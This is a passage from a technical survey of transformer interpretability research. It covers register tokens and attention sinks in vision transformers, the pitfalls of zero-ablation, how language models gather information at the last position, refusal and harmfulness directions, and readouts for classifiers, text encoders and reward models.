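Jiang and colleagues traced the outliers in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to about ten neurons in its MLPs. For each of these neurons, they copied its highest activation across all tokens to a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier then appeared at the chosen position. When that position was an added token that started as all zeros, the token worked like a register, even though the model had never been trained with one.

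They repeated this in the large DINOv2 model. A probe on the untrained register classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, the same as a probe on the outlier patches and slightly better than one on a trained register (83.1%). Object discovery improved from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model with trained registers.

Moving an outlier onto a patch also tests whether the outlier displaces the patch's information. CLIP often misclassifies an object when someone has written the name of a different object on it. These attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% after Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the text. The model had largely lost access to the text, which supports Darcet and colleagues' interpretation of their probe results.

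Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the information the outliers hold. Completely silencing the neurons cut OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one extra key and value, averaged over 1,000 pictures. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, even though these additions were the same for every picture. The model needed something to attend to, but the additions did not need to contain information about the picture.

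An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many positions. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two uses for such a token. An attention head's weights must sum to one, even when the head has nothing to contribute. If nearly all the weight goes to token s, the head's output is approximately s's value, v_s. In the first use, v_s is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In the second, v_s is not close to zero, and every position that attends to s receives roughly the same vector.

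Fesser and colleagues found that in DINOv2's largest model, sinks with near-zero values occur mainly in the early and middle layers, and sinks that spread a shared vector occur mainly in the deeper layers. In the version with registers, the registers took over both roles. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a related view that outlier tokens stay largely constant across inputs and act as a built-in bias on attention. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) similarly found that extreme activations at a few tokens in language models produce nearly constant states, which work like extra parameters.

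### What the class token collects in the last layer

People often explain a vision transformer's output with a map of how much attention the class token pays to each patch in the last layer. This assumes that the class token gets its information from the patches in that layer. In a model with registers, the attention output has two parts:

o = Σ_patches a_i v_i + Σ_registers a_j v_j

where a is an attention weight and v a value. The map shows only the weights in the first sum.

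Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, measured how much the class token attended to patches and to registers in four DINOv2 models with 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters. In the two smaller models, the class token attended mainly to patches. In the two larger ones, it attended more to the registers. In the largest, the split varied widely between pictures, and for some the class token almost ignored the patches.

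A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because the value it multiplies may be small or may duplicate what the patches supply. Lappe and Giese therefore rebuilt the output from the patches alone and from the registers alone, each time setting the attention weights on the other group to zero. They used CKA to measure how well each rebuilt output preserved the similarities between images. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. That match broke down as the models grew, and in the largest, the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches did.

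They also trained a classifier on the full output, using one picture from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and then tested it on the output from the patches alone. It performed poorly on the two larger models.

A clean attention map can therefore mislead. Registers remove the stray bright spots, so the map of the largest model looks easier to interpret. But in one of Lappe and Giese's examples, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. They note that not every image gives such an extreme result. The map shows how the class token divides its attention among the patches, but not how little of the output may come from them. A user checking whether a classifier relies on the object and not the background could be reassured by a map that highlights the object, even if those patches barely contribute in that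 layer.

The class token's own residual connection has a similar effect. Each layer adds its attention output to the token's existing state, so even a model without registers can carry most of the answer into the last layer. An attention map doesn't show the existing state's contribution either. Lappe and Giese compared the sizes of the attention output and the existing state in the original DINOv2 models. In the three smaller models, both mattered, and the class token changed sharply in the last layer. In the largest, the existing state dominated and was already close to the final one.

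They recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers. CaiT comes close to this design because it adds its class token only for the final stage. The recommended design would still have to prevent the patch tokens from storing global information.

Depth may account for part of the trend with size. The two smaller models have 12 layers, while the larger ones have 24 and 40, so the last layer does a smaller share of the computation in the larger models. The larger models' class tokens might still collect most of their information from patches, but a few layers earlier. Registers also start the same for every picture, so any information they hold about a particular picture originally came from its patches. Rebuilding the output over the last quarter of each model would be a fairer comparison than using one layer.

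### Whether registers differ between pictures

In the largest model, the register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between pictures, which suggests that it holds nothing about any particular one. Lappe and Giese explain why this doesn't follow. A few dimensions have extreme values in every picture, and they dominate the comparison. Suppose each register activation is a shared vector of length 30 plus a picture-specific vector of length 1, with all of these at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between two pictures is then

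30² / (30² + 1²) = 900/901 ≈ 0.9989

although the picture-specific part is intact. Layer normalisation scales down the extreme dimensions before attention computes keys and values, so later computation can use the rest. Whether it does use them is a separate question, which requires changing the registers.

### Zeros and plausible replacements

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, ran that test on small and base-size versions of DINOv2 with registers and its successor, DINOv3. After every layer, they replaced all four registers with zeros, the layer's average activation, random noise with the same mean and variance, or the registers from other images. One linear classifier then used the final class token, and another used the patches to label image regions. The table gives the results for the small models.

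| Registers replaced with | DINOv2 classification | DINOv3 classification | DINOv3 region labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 62.0% | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% | 47.6 |
| Average activation | 67.0% | 62.1% | 78.6 |
| Matched noise | 67.0% | 62.0% | 78.6 |
| Registers of other pictures | 67.8% | 62.0% | 78.6 |

Zeroing four random patches instead of the registers lowered performance by at most one percentage point. The other three replacements for the registers also destroy the information about the particular picture, but changed the results by about a point or less. A researcher who had only tried zeroing would have concluded that the registers hold something essential. The base-size models showed the same pattern.

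The zeroing result can easily mislead. For example, Parodi's earlier blog post on these experiments, *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, reported that average activations preserved accuracy, but still called registers "load-bearing" and advised practitioners to include them among the features they extract. That advice doesn't follow, because a token can be essential to attention inside the model without being useful to a head. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reading the registers.

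### Why zeros exaggerate dependence

Layer normalisation turns a register of zeros into a vector that is the same for every register and image. The next layer computes the register's key and value from that vector, so the key no longer attracts the usual amount of attention, and the usual shared update is missing from the value.

In the small DINOv3 model, the class token places 29.1% of its last-layer attention on registers. If zeroing reduced this to nothing, the class token would receive 41% more from every other token, because the remaining weights would have to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.291), or 1.41, to sum to one again. The same problem affects every position that attends to the registers, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. Parodi and colleagues found that the last layer's attention patterns diverged from normal by 0.177 when they zeroed the registers and by 0.001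 when they used average activations instead, where zero means no change.

This may also explain why, in the blog post, zeroing all four of DINOv3's registers together reduced performance by 36.6 points, while the drops from zeroing them one at a time added up to 7.0. As long as one register remains, it can probably absorb much of the displaced attention.

A replacement value needs to resemble the values that normally occur at that site, which are sometimes close to zero, so replacing a value with zeros is not always harmful. Fesser and colleagues changed the values of sinks but not their keys. When a sink's value was already close to zero, setting it to zero had little effect, while giving it an ordinary token's value was disruptive. When a sink spread a shared vector, removing its contribution was harmful, but substituting another sink's value did much less damage than substituting an ordinary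 token's.

Parodi and colleagues' comparison of the registers with the class token is less informative than it looks. Replacing the class token with its average reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance, and they take this as evidence that its content, unlike the registers', is specific to the picture. But they also replaced it after the last layer, where the classifier reads it. The classifier then received the same vector for every picture, so accuracy had to fall to chance whatever the model had learned. The two tests are not equivalent, because the registers' final activations never reach the classifier.

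Parodi and colleagues replaced tokens throughout the network, so their results don't show whether the class token is as replaceable as a register in the early layers. A fairer test would stop replacing the class token several layers before the end.

The objection to zeroing also applies to another conclusion by Parodi and colleagues. Zeroing the class token lowered the region-labelling score from 70.8 to 33.7 in the small DINOv2 model without registers, but by less than one point in the models with registers. They conclude that registers keep the patches from depending on the class token. Fesser and colleagues found that the class token is the main attention sink in the early layers of larger DINOv2 models. If that is also true of the small model, zeroing the class token would disrupt attention even if the patches used none of the information in it. Shuffling the class tokens instead of zeroing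 them would distinguish these explanations.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Lappe and Giese found that registers dominate the class token's last-layer attention output, while Parodi and colleagues found that the contents of registers hardly matter. The two results come from different models. Parodi and colleagues tested only the small and base sizes, where Lappe and Giese also found that the patches explain the output.

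The interventions differ too. Lappe and Giese removed the registers' contribution in one layer, whereas Parodi and colleagues kept a plausible contribution in every layer and removed only what was specific to the picture. A contribution can be large but nearly the same for every picture, in which case a classifier trained on the full output would fail without it but would work with an average in its place.

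This cannot be the whole explanation for the largest model. CKA subtracts the average over all pictures, so a constant register contribution would not have lowered the patches' score. The contribution must vary from picture to picture. The registers' values may carry information about the picture, or they may be nearly fixed while the attention weights on them change. Lappe and Giese found that those weights vary widely in this model.

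I see no contradiction in the published results, but they leave open whether the largest models use the contents of their registers. Shuffling registers between images in the 300-million and 1.1-billion-parameter models would test this directly. If accuracy stayed the same, Parodi and colleagues' conclusion would extend to these sizes, but if it dropped sharply, the conclusion would hold only for smaller models. Parodi and colleagues tested only frozen models, and note that fine-tuned ones might depend more on what the registers hold.

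### Protecting sinks during pruning

Token pruning speeds up a vision transformer by discarding some of its patch tokens partway through. Pruning methods normally keep the class token and registers. SigLIP 2 has neither, so its sinks form on patches, where pruning can remove them. In November 2026, *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* tested the effect of this by keeping only random regions covering about 10% of the 441 patches after six of the 12 layers. It measured how often the model's prediction matched its prediction without pruning.

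| Model and change | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, random regions only | 8.7% |
| Also keeping five random patches | 11.7% |
| Also keeping the five patches with the highest norms | 36.6% |
| With an added empty register | 8.7% |
| With an untrained register made by Jiang and colleagues' method | 30.9% |
| DINOv3, class token and registers kept | 49.4% |
| DINOv3, class token and registers removed | 3.9% |

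The empty register made no difference, so an extra token helps only if it holds the activations that make it a sink. SigLIP 2's head pools the remaining patches, so keeping the five high-norm patches may help partly because the head reads them directly.

For DINOv3, the head in this comparison read only the patch average, so removing the class token and registers could affect the prediction only through attention in the remaining layers. When they were removed after nine layers instead of six, 36.0% of predictions survived, compared with 55.2% when they stayed. By then, the patches had presumably received most of what they needed. Like zeroing, removing a token eliminates both its contents and its role as an attention sink, and the experiment removed the class token and registers together. The result shows that the model needs at least some of these tokens to be present, but not that it needs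 the information they hold about the picture.

The paper did not test protecting high-norm patches within any existing pruning method, and SigLIP 2 was its only model without a class token or registers. But SigLIP image encoders are common in vision-language models, so engineers who prune them should check whether their method keeps these patches. Methods that rank patches by attention may already keep them, because sinks receive so much attention.

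## Language models that read the last position to predict the next token

When a language model begins its reply, the output head reads only the last position of the prompt. The earlier positions can affect the first token of the reply only through attention, much like register tokens in a vision transformer. But unlike with registers, the model was trained to predict the next token at each of these positions.

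### What the training signal favours

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the training gradient at each position into two terms. Writing h_i for the activation at position i after some layer, and ℓ_i for the loss on the token that follows position i, the same split gives

gradient at h_i = ∂ℓ_i/∂h_i + Σ_{j>i} ∂ℓ_j/∂h_i

The prediction term, ∂ℓ_i/∂h_i, trains the position to predict its own next token. The storage term, which is the sum, trains it to store information that later positions use. The storage term reaches the position only through keys and values that later positions read in the layers above, so it is exactly zero after the last layer.

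The output head reads only the last position, so everything the answer depends on must reach that position before the last attention layer has run. We expect the answer to build up there in the late layers. Information that helps only with later text becomes less useful as fewer layers remain, so it may fade near the top. The architecture doesn't force it to fade, because the residual stream keeps whatever the layers don't remove. Leftover information harms the prediction only if it distorts the logits or takes up capacity the prediction needs.

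The causal mask also prevents a summary of a sentence from forming before the sentence's end. *BOS Summary* (2026) points out that the first token of a text can attend only to itself, so it can't collect information about the rest of the text as a class token does.

### Arithmetic at the last position

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, measured how late the last position can start collecting the information needed for the answer. They had Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, answer sums such as 42 + 20 + 15 in one token. In the early layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over many problems that had the same token in the same place. The activation at "42" could still represent the number 42 in an addition problem, but it no longer contained information about the other two numbers.

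The model kept its accuracy when they did this for the first 15 layers, and lost it when they added one more. In the later layers, they then let only the last position attend to other tokens, and only in two layers. (Every token could still attend to itself and to the first token, which the model needed as an attention sink.) The restricted model solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model had solved. So two layers of attention in the middle of the network were enough to bring the numbers to the last position, and the rest of the computation happened at that position alone.

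The same restrictions worked less well for multiplication, where the model kept 71% of its correct answers, and 50% in the newer Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment shows that the last position can do the whole calculation, but the intact model may also add the first two numbers at an earlier position. Mamidanna and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on two-step factual questions, in which models resolved the first step in early layers and passed the result to the last position.

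### From the current token to the next

Each position starts with the embedding of its own token and must end with a prediction of the next one. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where this change happens. They passed the activations from every layer of Gemma-2-2B through the model's unembedding and checked whether the top five tokens included the current token or the next one. Across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the early layers mostly gave the current token and the late layers mostly gave the next one, with the change at around layer 17 of 26.

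They confirmed this with a measure that doesn't depend on a top-five cutoff. If e_i is the embedding of the current token and e_{i+1} that of the next, the position of an activation h between them is

(h − e_i) · (e_{i+1} − e_i) / ‖e_{i+1} − e_i‖²

which is 0 at the current token and 1 at the next. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B also changed over deep in the network, though at different depths. The change is gradual and varies from token to token. In one sentence, the position at "chord" gave the next word, "into", from layer 18 onwards, while the position before it still gave its own word, "musical", up to layer 20.

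The head's design guarantees that a trained model's activations will favour the next token by the last layer, but training determines how late in the network this happens. The unembedding detects only information in the output's format, so the result doesn't show that information about the current token disappears. When applied to middle-layer activations, the unembedding often produced meaningless words, but those activations clearly hold information, since the later layers compute the prediction from them.

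Lys and colleagues suspected that information left over from the current token interferes with predicting the next one. They trained small models that could learn at which layer to weaken the residual stream, and this improved scores on four text collections by 0.3 to 0.8 points. But when the researchers fixed the layer themselves, weakening the stream at the first layer worked best. Interference with the output should matter least there, so the gains are not good evidence for this explanation.

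### Information that the next token does not need

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) removed the storage term to find out how much models depend on it. In their myopic training, no gradient passes from a later prediction back to an earlier position. In one synthetic task, each target was the sum of the sines of the ten previous inputs, so computing an input's sine when it arrived helped only with later predictions. A normally trained transformer had an error of 0.007, compared with 1.26 for the myopic one, the same as a model that always answers zero.

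On ordinary text, myopic training hurt a GPT-2-sized model much less. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly leave "breadcrumbs", information that helps predict the next token and happens to help with later ones too. Storing information only for later use mattered more in larger models, such as one with 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, come closest to testing whether unneeded information fades. They trained a transformer to predict legal next moves in random games of Othello, written as lists of moves. At any point in a game, only some squares affect which moves are legal. Linear probes recovered the contents of those squares better than the contents of the others, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

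The irrelevant squares were still decodable with above-chance accuracy. To explain why, Rofin and colleagues repeated the training run and traced how much each source of gradient contributed to representing each square. For irrelevant squares, the prediction term's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but the storage term contributed positively. Training at other positions also contributed positively, through the weights that all positions share.

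For language, they trained tiny models on children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as they did with ordinary training. Simple syntax helps predict the next word, so learning it doesn't require a storage term. The large rise in loss is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that small models depend little on storage. The two groups used different texts and model sizes, and I don't know which difference matters.

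Syntactic information might be expected to fade once a model has used it, and *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like an example in an 8-billion-parameter Greek model. In Greek, the verb of a relative clause can come before or after its subject without changing the meaning. A probe distinguished the two orders best in the middle layers and was close to chance in the final ones.

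Zacharopoulos and colleagues argue that the late layers re-encode word order rather than lose it. When they trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 and applied it to early layers, it labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as having the usual order. But it also gave that label to 98.0% of the sentences that did have the usual order, so its overall accuracy was 49.3%. A probe would behave the same way if its threshold didn't suit early-layer activations. Re-encoding is better supported by the probe's scores, which ranked the two groups of early-layer activations in reverse more often than chance, and by the probe weights, which changed sign around layer 22.

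Neither interpretation is secure, because the probe received only four summary statistics of the activations (the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), computed over all the tokens after the start of the clause. Word order could still be easy to decode from individual tokens in the last layers even if it did not affect these statistics. The Othello experiment is stronger evidence for fading because it uses ordinary probes to compare needed and unneeded information in the same model, although the unneeded information does not disappear completely.

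### Summaries at punctuation

Earlier positions can also process information before passing it on. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues first described this for sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, ending with a prompt such as "John feels very". The model's preference for "excited" over "nervous" depended partly on the commas after the phrases about parties, although a comma has no sentiment of its own.

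They tested this by patching in activations from a story with the opposite preferences. They held the attention weights fixed so that the model could not compensate by attending less to the altered commas. Patching the words of the phrases reduced the difference between the two logits by 38%, patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, and patching both reduced it by 75%.

Tigges and colleagues then inserted irrelevant text, such as a description of John's hat, after each phrase. They divided the effect of patching the phrase's final full stop by the effect of patching the phrase itself. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. At the longest distance, patching the full stop had slightly more effect than patching the words it summarised. The ratio can rise because the full stops gain influence or because the phrases lose it, and the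 published figures don't separate the two.

The effect also appeared in real film reviews. On reviews the model had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy to 62%. Removing it from the commas alone lowered accuracy to 82%, so the commas accounted for nearly half the loss. Removing random directions from every token had almost no effect.

Later evidence suggests that models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. At each layer, they zeroed the activations of either all full stops and question marks or all other tokens. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for accurate answers in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma.

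These counts probably overstate the role of summaries in GPT-2. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was sufficient. The question mark ends the example prompt, so it may be the position that the head reads. If so, it must be sufficient after the last layer, whatever the model has learned. Zeroing a token can also disrupt attention regardless of what the token holds, as the register experiments showed.

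A second test by Chauhan and colleagues avoids both problems. They replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different prompt, then asked about a fact from that prompt. In the DeepSeek model, the answer matched the transplanted fact about 60% of the time at layer 4 and about 20% at other layers. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma hardly responded. This supports the idea that full stops carry sentence content in DeepSeek and GPT-2, but the test didn't measure distance again.

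*Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) offers weaker support. Its method learns a weighted sum of a prompt's token activations that can replace the whole prompt. The largest weight usually fell on a content word, but in about 10% of cases it fell on the final punctuation mark.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Chat models wrap each request in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the user's last word and the reply. The head predicts the first word of the reply from the position of the last template token, and this first word often indicates whether the model will refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses the probabilities at this position as a quick estimate of refusal, and notes that Gemma's refusals generally begin with "I".

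Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether a model's judgement that a request is harmful is internally the same as its decision to refuse. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so they studied the exceptions. They first located two clusters of activations, one for refused harmful requests and one for accepted harmless requests. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for refused harmless requests and which was closer to those for accepted harmful requests.

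At the last token of the user's instruction, requests clustered by harmfulness, so a harmless request was closer to other harmless ones even when the model refused it. At the last template token, requests clustered by whether the model refused them.

Both positions can attend to the whole instruction, so the causal mask can't explain this difference. The readout explains part of it. Information about whether to refuse must reach the last template token by the final layer, because the model predicts the first token of its reply there. The last instruction token normally precedes a fixed template marker, and predicting that marker requires no judgement about harm, so information about harmfulness at that position is useful mainly to later positions. But clustering shows only which distinction contributes most to the distances between activations. Harmfulness may still be decodable at the last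 template token, in directions that contribute less.

To test whether the model uses these representations, Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token and added it to the model's activations as it processed harmless requests. The model then refused those requests. Adding the refusal direction also made the model refuse, so refusal alone doesn't distinguish the two directions.

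They therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

That unchanged "No" is weak evidence on its own, because "No" is also a word of refusal, and the refusal direction could favour it whatever the model's judgement. Harmful requests are more informative. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which would literally mean that the request was harmless. The refusal direction thus seems to promote words of refusal, while the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment.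 In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

*HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and fine-tunes models to couple them at both prompt and response positions. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal as a monitor, so the choice of position matters in practice.

### Answers that the output does not express

Information can also fail to affect the answer when it is at the position that the head reads. Suppose the permitted answers are "Yes" and "No", with output vectors w_Yes and w_No. If h is the final activation at the last position, after normalisation, then

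logit(Yes) − logit(No) = (w_Yes − w_No) · h

Any part of h at right angles to w_Yes − w_No has no effect on the difference between the Yes and No logits. A probe can use another direction, so it can recover an answer that the head's choice between these two words does not reflect.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a large gap between what a probe can read at the last position and what the model answers. They asked models about cause and effect in fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe at the last prompt token on questions that agree with common sense, then applied it to 80 that don't. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe gave the answer supported by the text at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes/no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

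On these questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 26% when asked a yes-or-no question about whether one thing caused another, and 99% when asked to choose the direction of the effect from two options labelled A and B. The model therefore has the information needed to answer. But changing the question also changes the computation that leads up to the head, so this doesn't prove that the finished answer was already present under the yes-or-no format.

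It is less certain that the probe recovered an answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label in their main experiment is partly confounded with the format of the question, so the probe may have relied on the wording. They built stricter tests in which the answer was harder to infer from the wording. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe and the model's yes/no answers were both correct on every item in these tests. The results therefore support the probe but do not show that it recovered an answer the model had not expressed. When the researchers left two matched groups of questions out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, while the model still answered every question correctly.

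The interventions had mixed results. Removing the probe-related direction near the end of the 7-billion-parameter model reduced the difference between its predictions for paired questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Pushing the activation along the probe-related direction did not reliably change any answers. Replacing the entire activation at layer 27 of a 28-layer model with one from a common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. However, the last position's activation at that layer is nearly the output, so the replacement may simply have carried over the other question's answer.

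In Tiwari and colleagues' earlier result for Gemma-2-9B, a truthfulness probe and the model's answer relied on mostly different features. This is stronger evidence than Ding and Zhang's gap that the head can ignore decodable information at the position it reads. The gap is consistent with that result, but the confound makes the size of the gap uncertain.

### Moving the read position

These studies' results are consistent with the view that the output head affects where a model stores its answer. But none of the studies varies the head, for example by replacing the unembedding with a classifier, so they don't separate the head's effect from the effects of the training text, the causal mask or the model's size.

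Monea and colleagues kept the form of the output head but changed the positions it reads. They inserted an extra "predict" token after every word token and applied the loss only at the predict tokens. Later positions could attend to all earlier word tokens but only to recent predict tokens, so the word tokens became the model's long-term memory. They trained models of five sizes from scratch.

As intended, the change caused the word tokens to receive more of their gradient from later predictions than in a standard transformer, and the predict tokens to receive less. At 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy on five benchmarks also rose from 63.2% to 66.3%. A control model with the same extra tokens, but whose predict tokens also served as the long-term memory, reached 64.8%, so the extra computation explains only part of the gain.

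Monea and colleagues also limited each model's long-term memory to the 64 most recent positions. This raised the loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the model with separate roles as in the control, so moving the read position changed what the model stored for later use. They did not use probes to identify the stored information. In the new design, no prediction depends on a word token's activation after the last layer, so training does not directly favor replacing its contents with a guess at the next word. If the output head's requirements cause unneeded information to fade, Rofin and colleagues' probes should show less fading at these word tokens than in a standard transformer.

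## Classifier and reward heads on language models

A classifier or reward model gives one answer for a whole text instead of predicting the next word, so its designer must choose what the head reads. Designers usually attach this head to a model trained with a different head, so the position it reads may at first hold little of the information the new task needs.

### BERT's class token

The class token in vision transformers comes from BERT, an early language model in which every token can attend to every other. BERT learns mainly by predicting hidden words, each from the final activation at its own position. The class token affects those predictions only if other tokens attend to it. A second task, predicting whether one passage follows another, gives the class token its own loss.

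Gao and Callan (2021), in *Condenser*, argue that this leaves the class token badly prepared to summarise a text. They cite an earlier analysis of BERT's attention, which found that in most middle layers the class token attends much as a word does, and other tokens don't attend to it. It attends broadly to the text only in the last layer.

To fix this, they made word prediction depend on the class token. They added a temporary two-layer head to the 12-layer model and continued pretraining. The head predicted the hidden words from the word tokens' representations after layer 6 and the class token's representation after layer 12, so anything layers 7 to 12 computed could reach it only through the class token. They then removed the head, leaving a model with BERT's architecture but different weights.

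With only 500 training pairs, the new model's sentence similarity ratings correlated at 0.766 with human ratings, compared with 0.686 for BERT's. With all of the roughly 6,000 pairs, the correlations were closer, at 0.856 and 0.825. On another task, judging whether two sentences come from the same section of a Wikipedia article, the models were almost equal even with 1,000 examples (73% and 72%). BERT's class token was trained on a very similar task, so it had probably already learned to collect the relevant information.

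The comparison is confounded because Gao and Callan trained their model for eight more passes through BERT's training texts but didn't give BERT the same extra training. The results don't show that only pretraining can prepare a class token, because BERT narrowed the gap when it had more fine-tuning data. Its class token's attention also changed sharply during fine-tuning, while the new model's changed little. It seems safer to conclude that a class token collects a text's meaning once some loss depends on it, and that fine-tuning alone needs more data to do this.

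In a model with a causal mask, a class token at the start of the text can't attend to the text after it, so training can't teach it to gather information from that text. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested several readouts for classifiers built on Llama-3.2-3B. On a task with five classes, the last token scored 0.853 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and the average of all tokens scored 0.864. A new class token at the start of the text scored 0.301 on that task and 0.000 on a task with 14 classes. The paper presents these results as support for reading the last token, but if the model kept its causal mask, the class token's position would explain its low scores. A class token at the end would have been a fairer test.

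### Pooling in text encoders

Text encoders turn passages into vectors so that a search engine, for example, can compare them. Many average their final tokens, and fine-tuning then applies the loss only to the average. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured what this does to the individual tokens. For n tokens h_j with mean m, they computed the relative spread

(1/n) Σ_j ‖h_j − m‖² / ‖m‖²

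The spread of token vectors around their mean was lower in GTE, an encoder fine-tuned from BERT, than in BERT, especially in the later layers. Hara and colleagues suggest that the mean reflects a text's meaning more reliably when the token vectors lie close to it, though they leave the cause open. The result resembles Raghu and colleagues' finding that single patches in a vision model with average pooling revealed almost as much as the mean. However, a large component shared by all texts would also lower the spread, so token vectors that lie close together do not necessarily each hold the text's meaning.

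Encoders that read a class token may underuse the later parts of long documents. In *LMK > CLS*, Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found that on documents of more than 8,192 tokens, the class token's attention in the last layer was concentrated near the start. Fine-tuning on longer texts reduced this bias but did not remove it. They attribute the bias to the model's position encoding, which weakens attention between distant tokens. They instead insert special tokens at intervals through the text and average only those tokens' representations. As the register experiments showed, attention weights don't measure how much each token contributes, so the attention pattern is only indirect evidence about what the class token misses.

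The best readout also depends on training. *Text2Token* (2025) reports that its own method works better with the last token, while an earlier method, LLM2Vec, works better with averaging.

Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, tried to measure causal effects. They fine-tuned the same encoder, ModernBERT, to recognise whether two academic passages have the same authors, and varied how the model compares the passages. One version averages each passage's tokens and compares the averages. Another, called late interaction, finds the best match for each token of passage a among the tokens of passage p:

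score(a, p) = Σ_i max_j cos(a_i, p_j)

In a search for passages by the same author, the top 20 results contained 12.1% of the correct passages with averaging and 48.5% with late interaction. Yet linear probes recovered stylistic features, such as word length and punctuation, equally well from both models at every layer. The probes did as well on an encoder that had never learned to identify authors.

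The patching results did differ between the models. Kulumba and colleagues took a passage by different authors and replaced its activations, one layer at a time, with those of a passage by the right authors. Most rankings recovered from layer 10 onwards in the averaging model, but only from layer 16 in the late-interaction model. They conclude that averaging forces a model to bring the evidence together earlier. They attribute this to the gradient, which averaging spreads evenly over all tokens and late interaction concentrates on the best matches.

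I would not rely on these layer numbers. The paper describes the patch as replacing all of a passage's activations at one layer. The layers above have no other input, so a patch in an early layer should make the model process one passage almost exactly as it would the other, however it compares them. The actual intervention must have differed from this description, perhaps by leaving some positions unchanged. The averaging model also read a learned mixture of all layers, not just the last, and this direct access to earlier layers could itself explain the earlier recovery. The probe results are more reliable, though they cover only the chosen features of style.

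### How a reward model reads a response

A reward model scores responses to prompts, and developers use its scores to train chat models. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, describe how to build one. They take a fine-tuned language model and replace its unembedding with a linear head that outputs a single number. At token k of a response, the score is

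r_k = w · h_k + b

where h_k is the final activation at that token, w is a learned vector and b is a constant. The head can compute a score at every token, but only r_K, the score at the end-of-text token, counts as the reward. Training uses pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

L_BT = −log σ(r_K of the preferred response − r_K of the rejected one)

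where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher.

Reading from the last token is the natural choice under a causal mask, but averaging over tokens can work nearly as well. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared readouts in a reward model for text, images and video. Across six benchmarks, average accuracy was 64.8% with each response's last token, 64.6% with the mean of its tokens, and 62.7% to 63.4% with combinations of its first and last tokens. They did not test whether the choice changed where the model stores its judgement.

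Scores at earlier tokens are hard to interpret. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model scores a short summary 0.65 at the end, but −4.99 and −7.04 at two neighbouring tokens in the middle. In all the reward models they examined, the scores before the end were almost always negative.

### Applying the loss at every token

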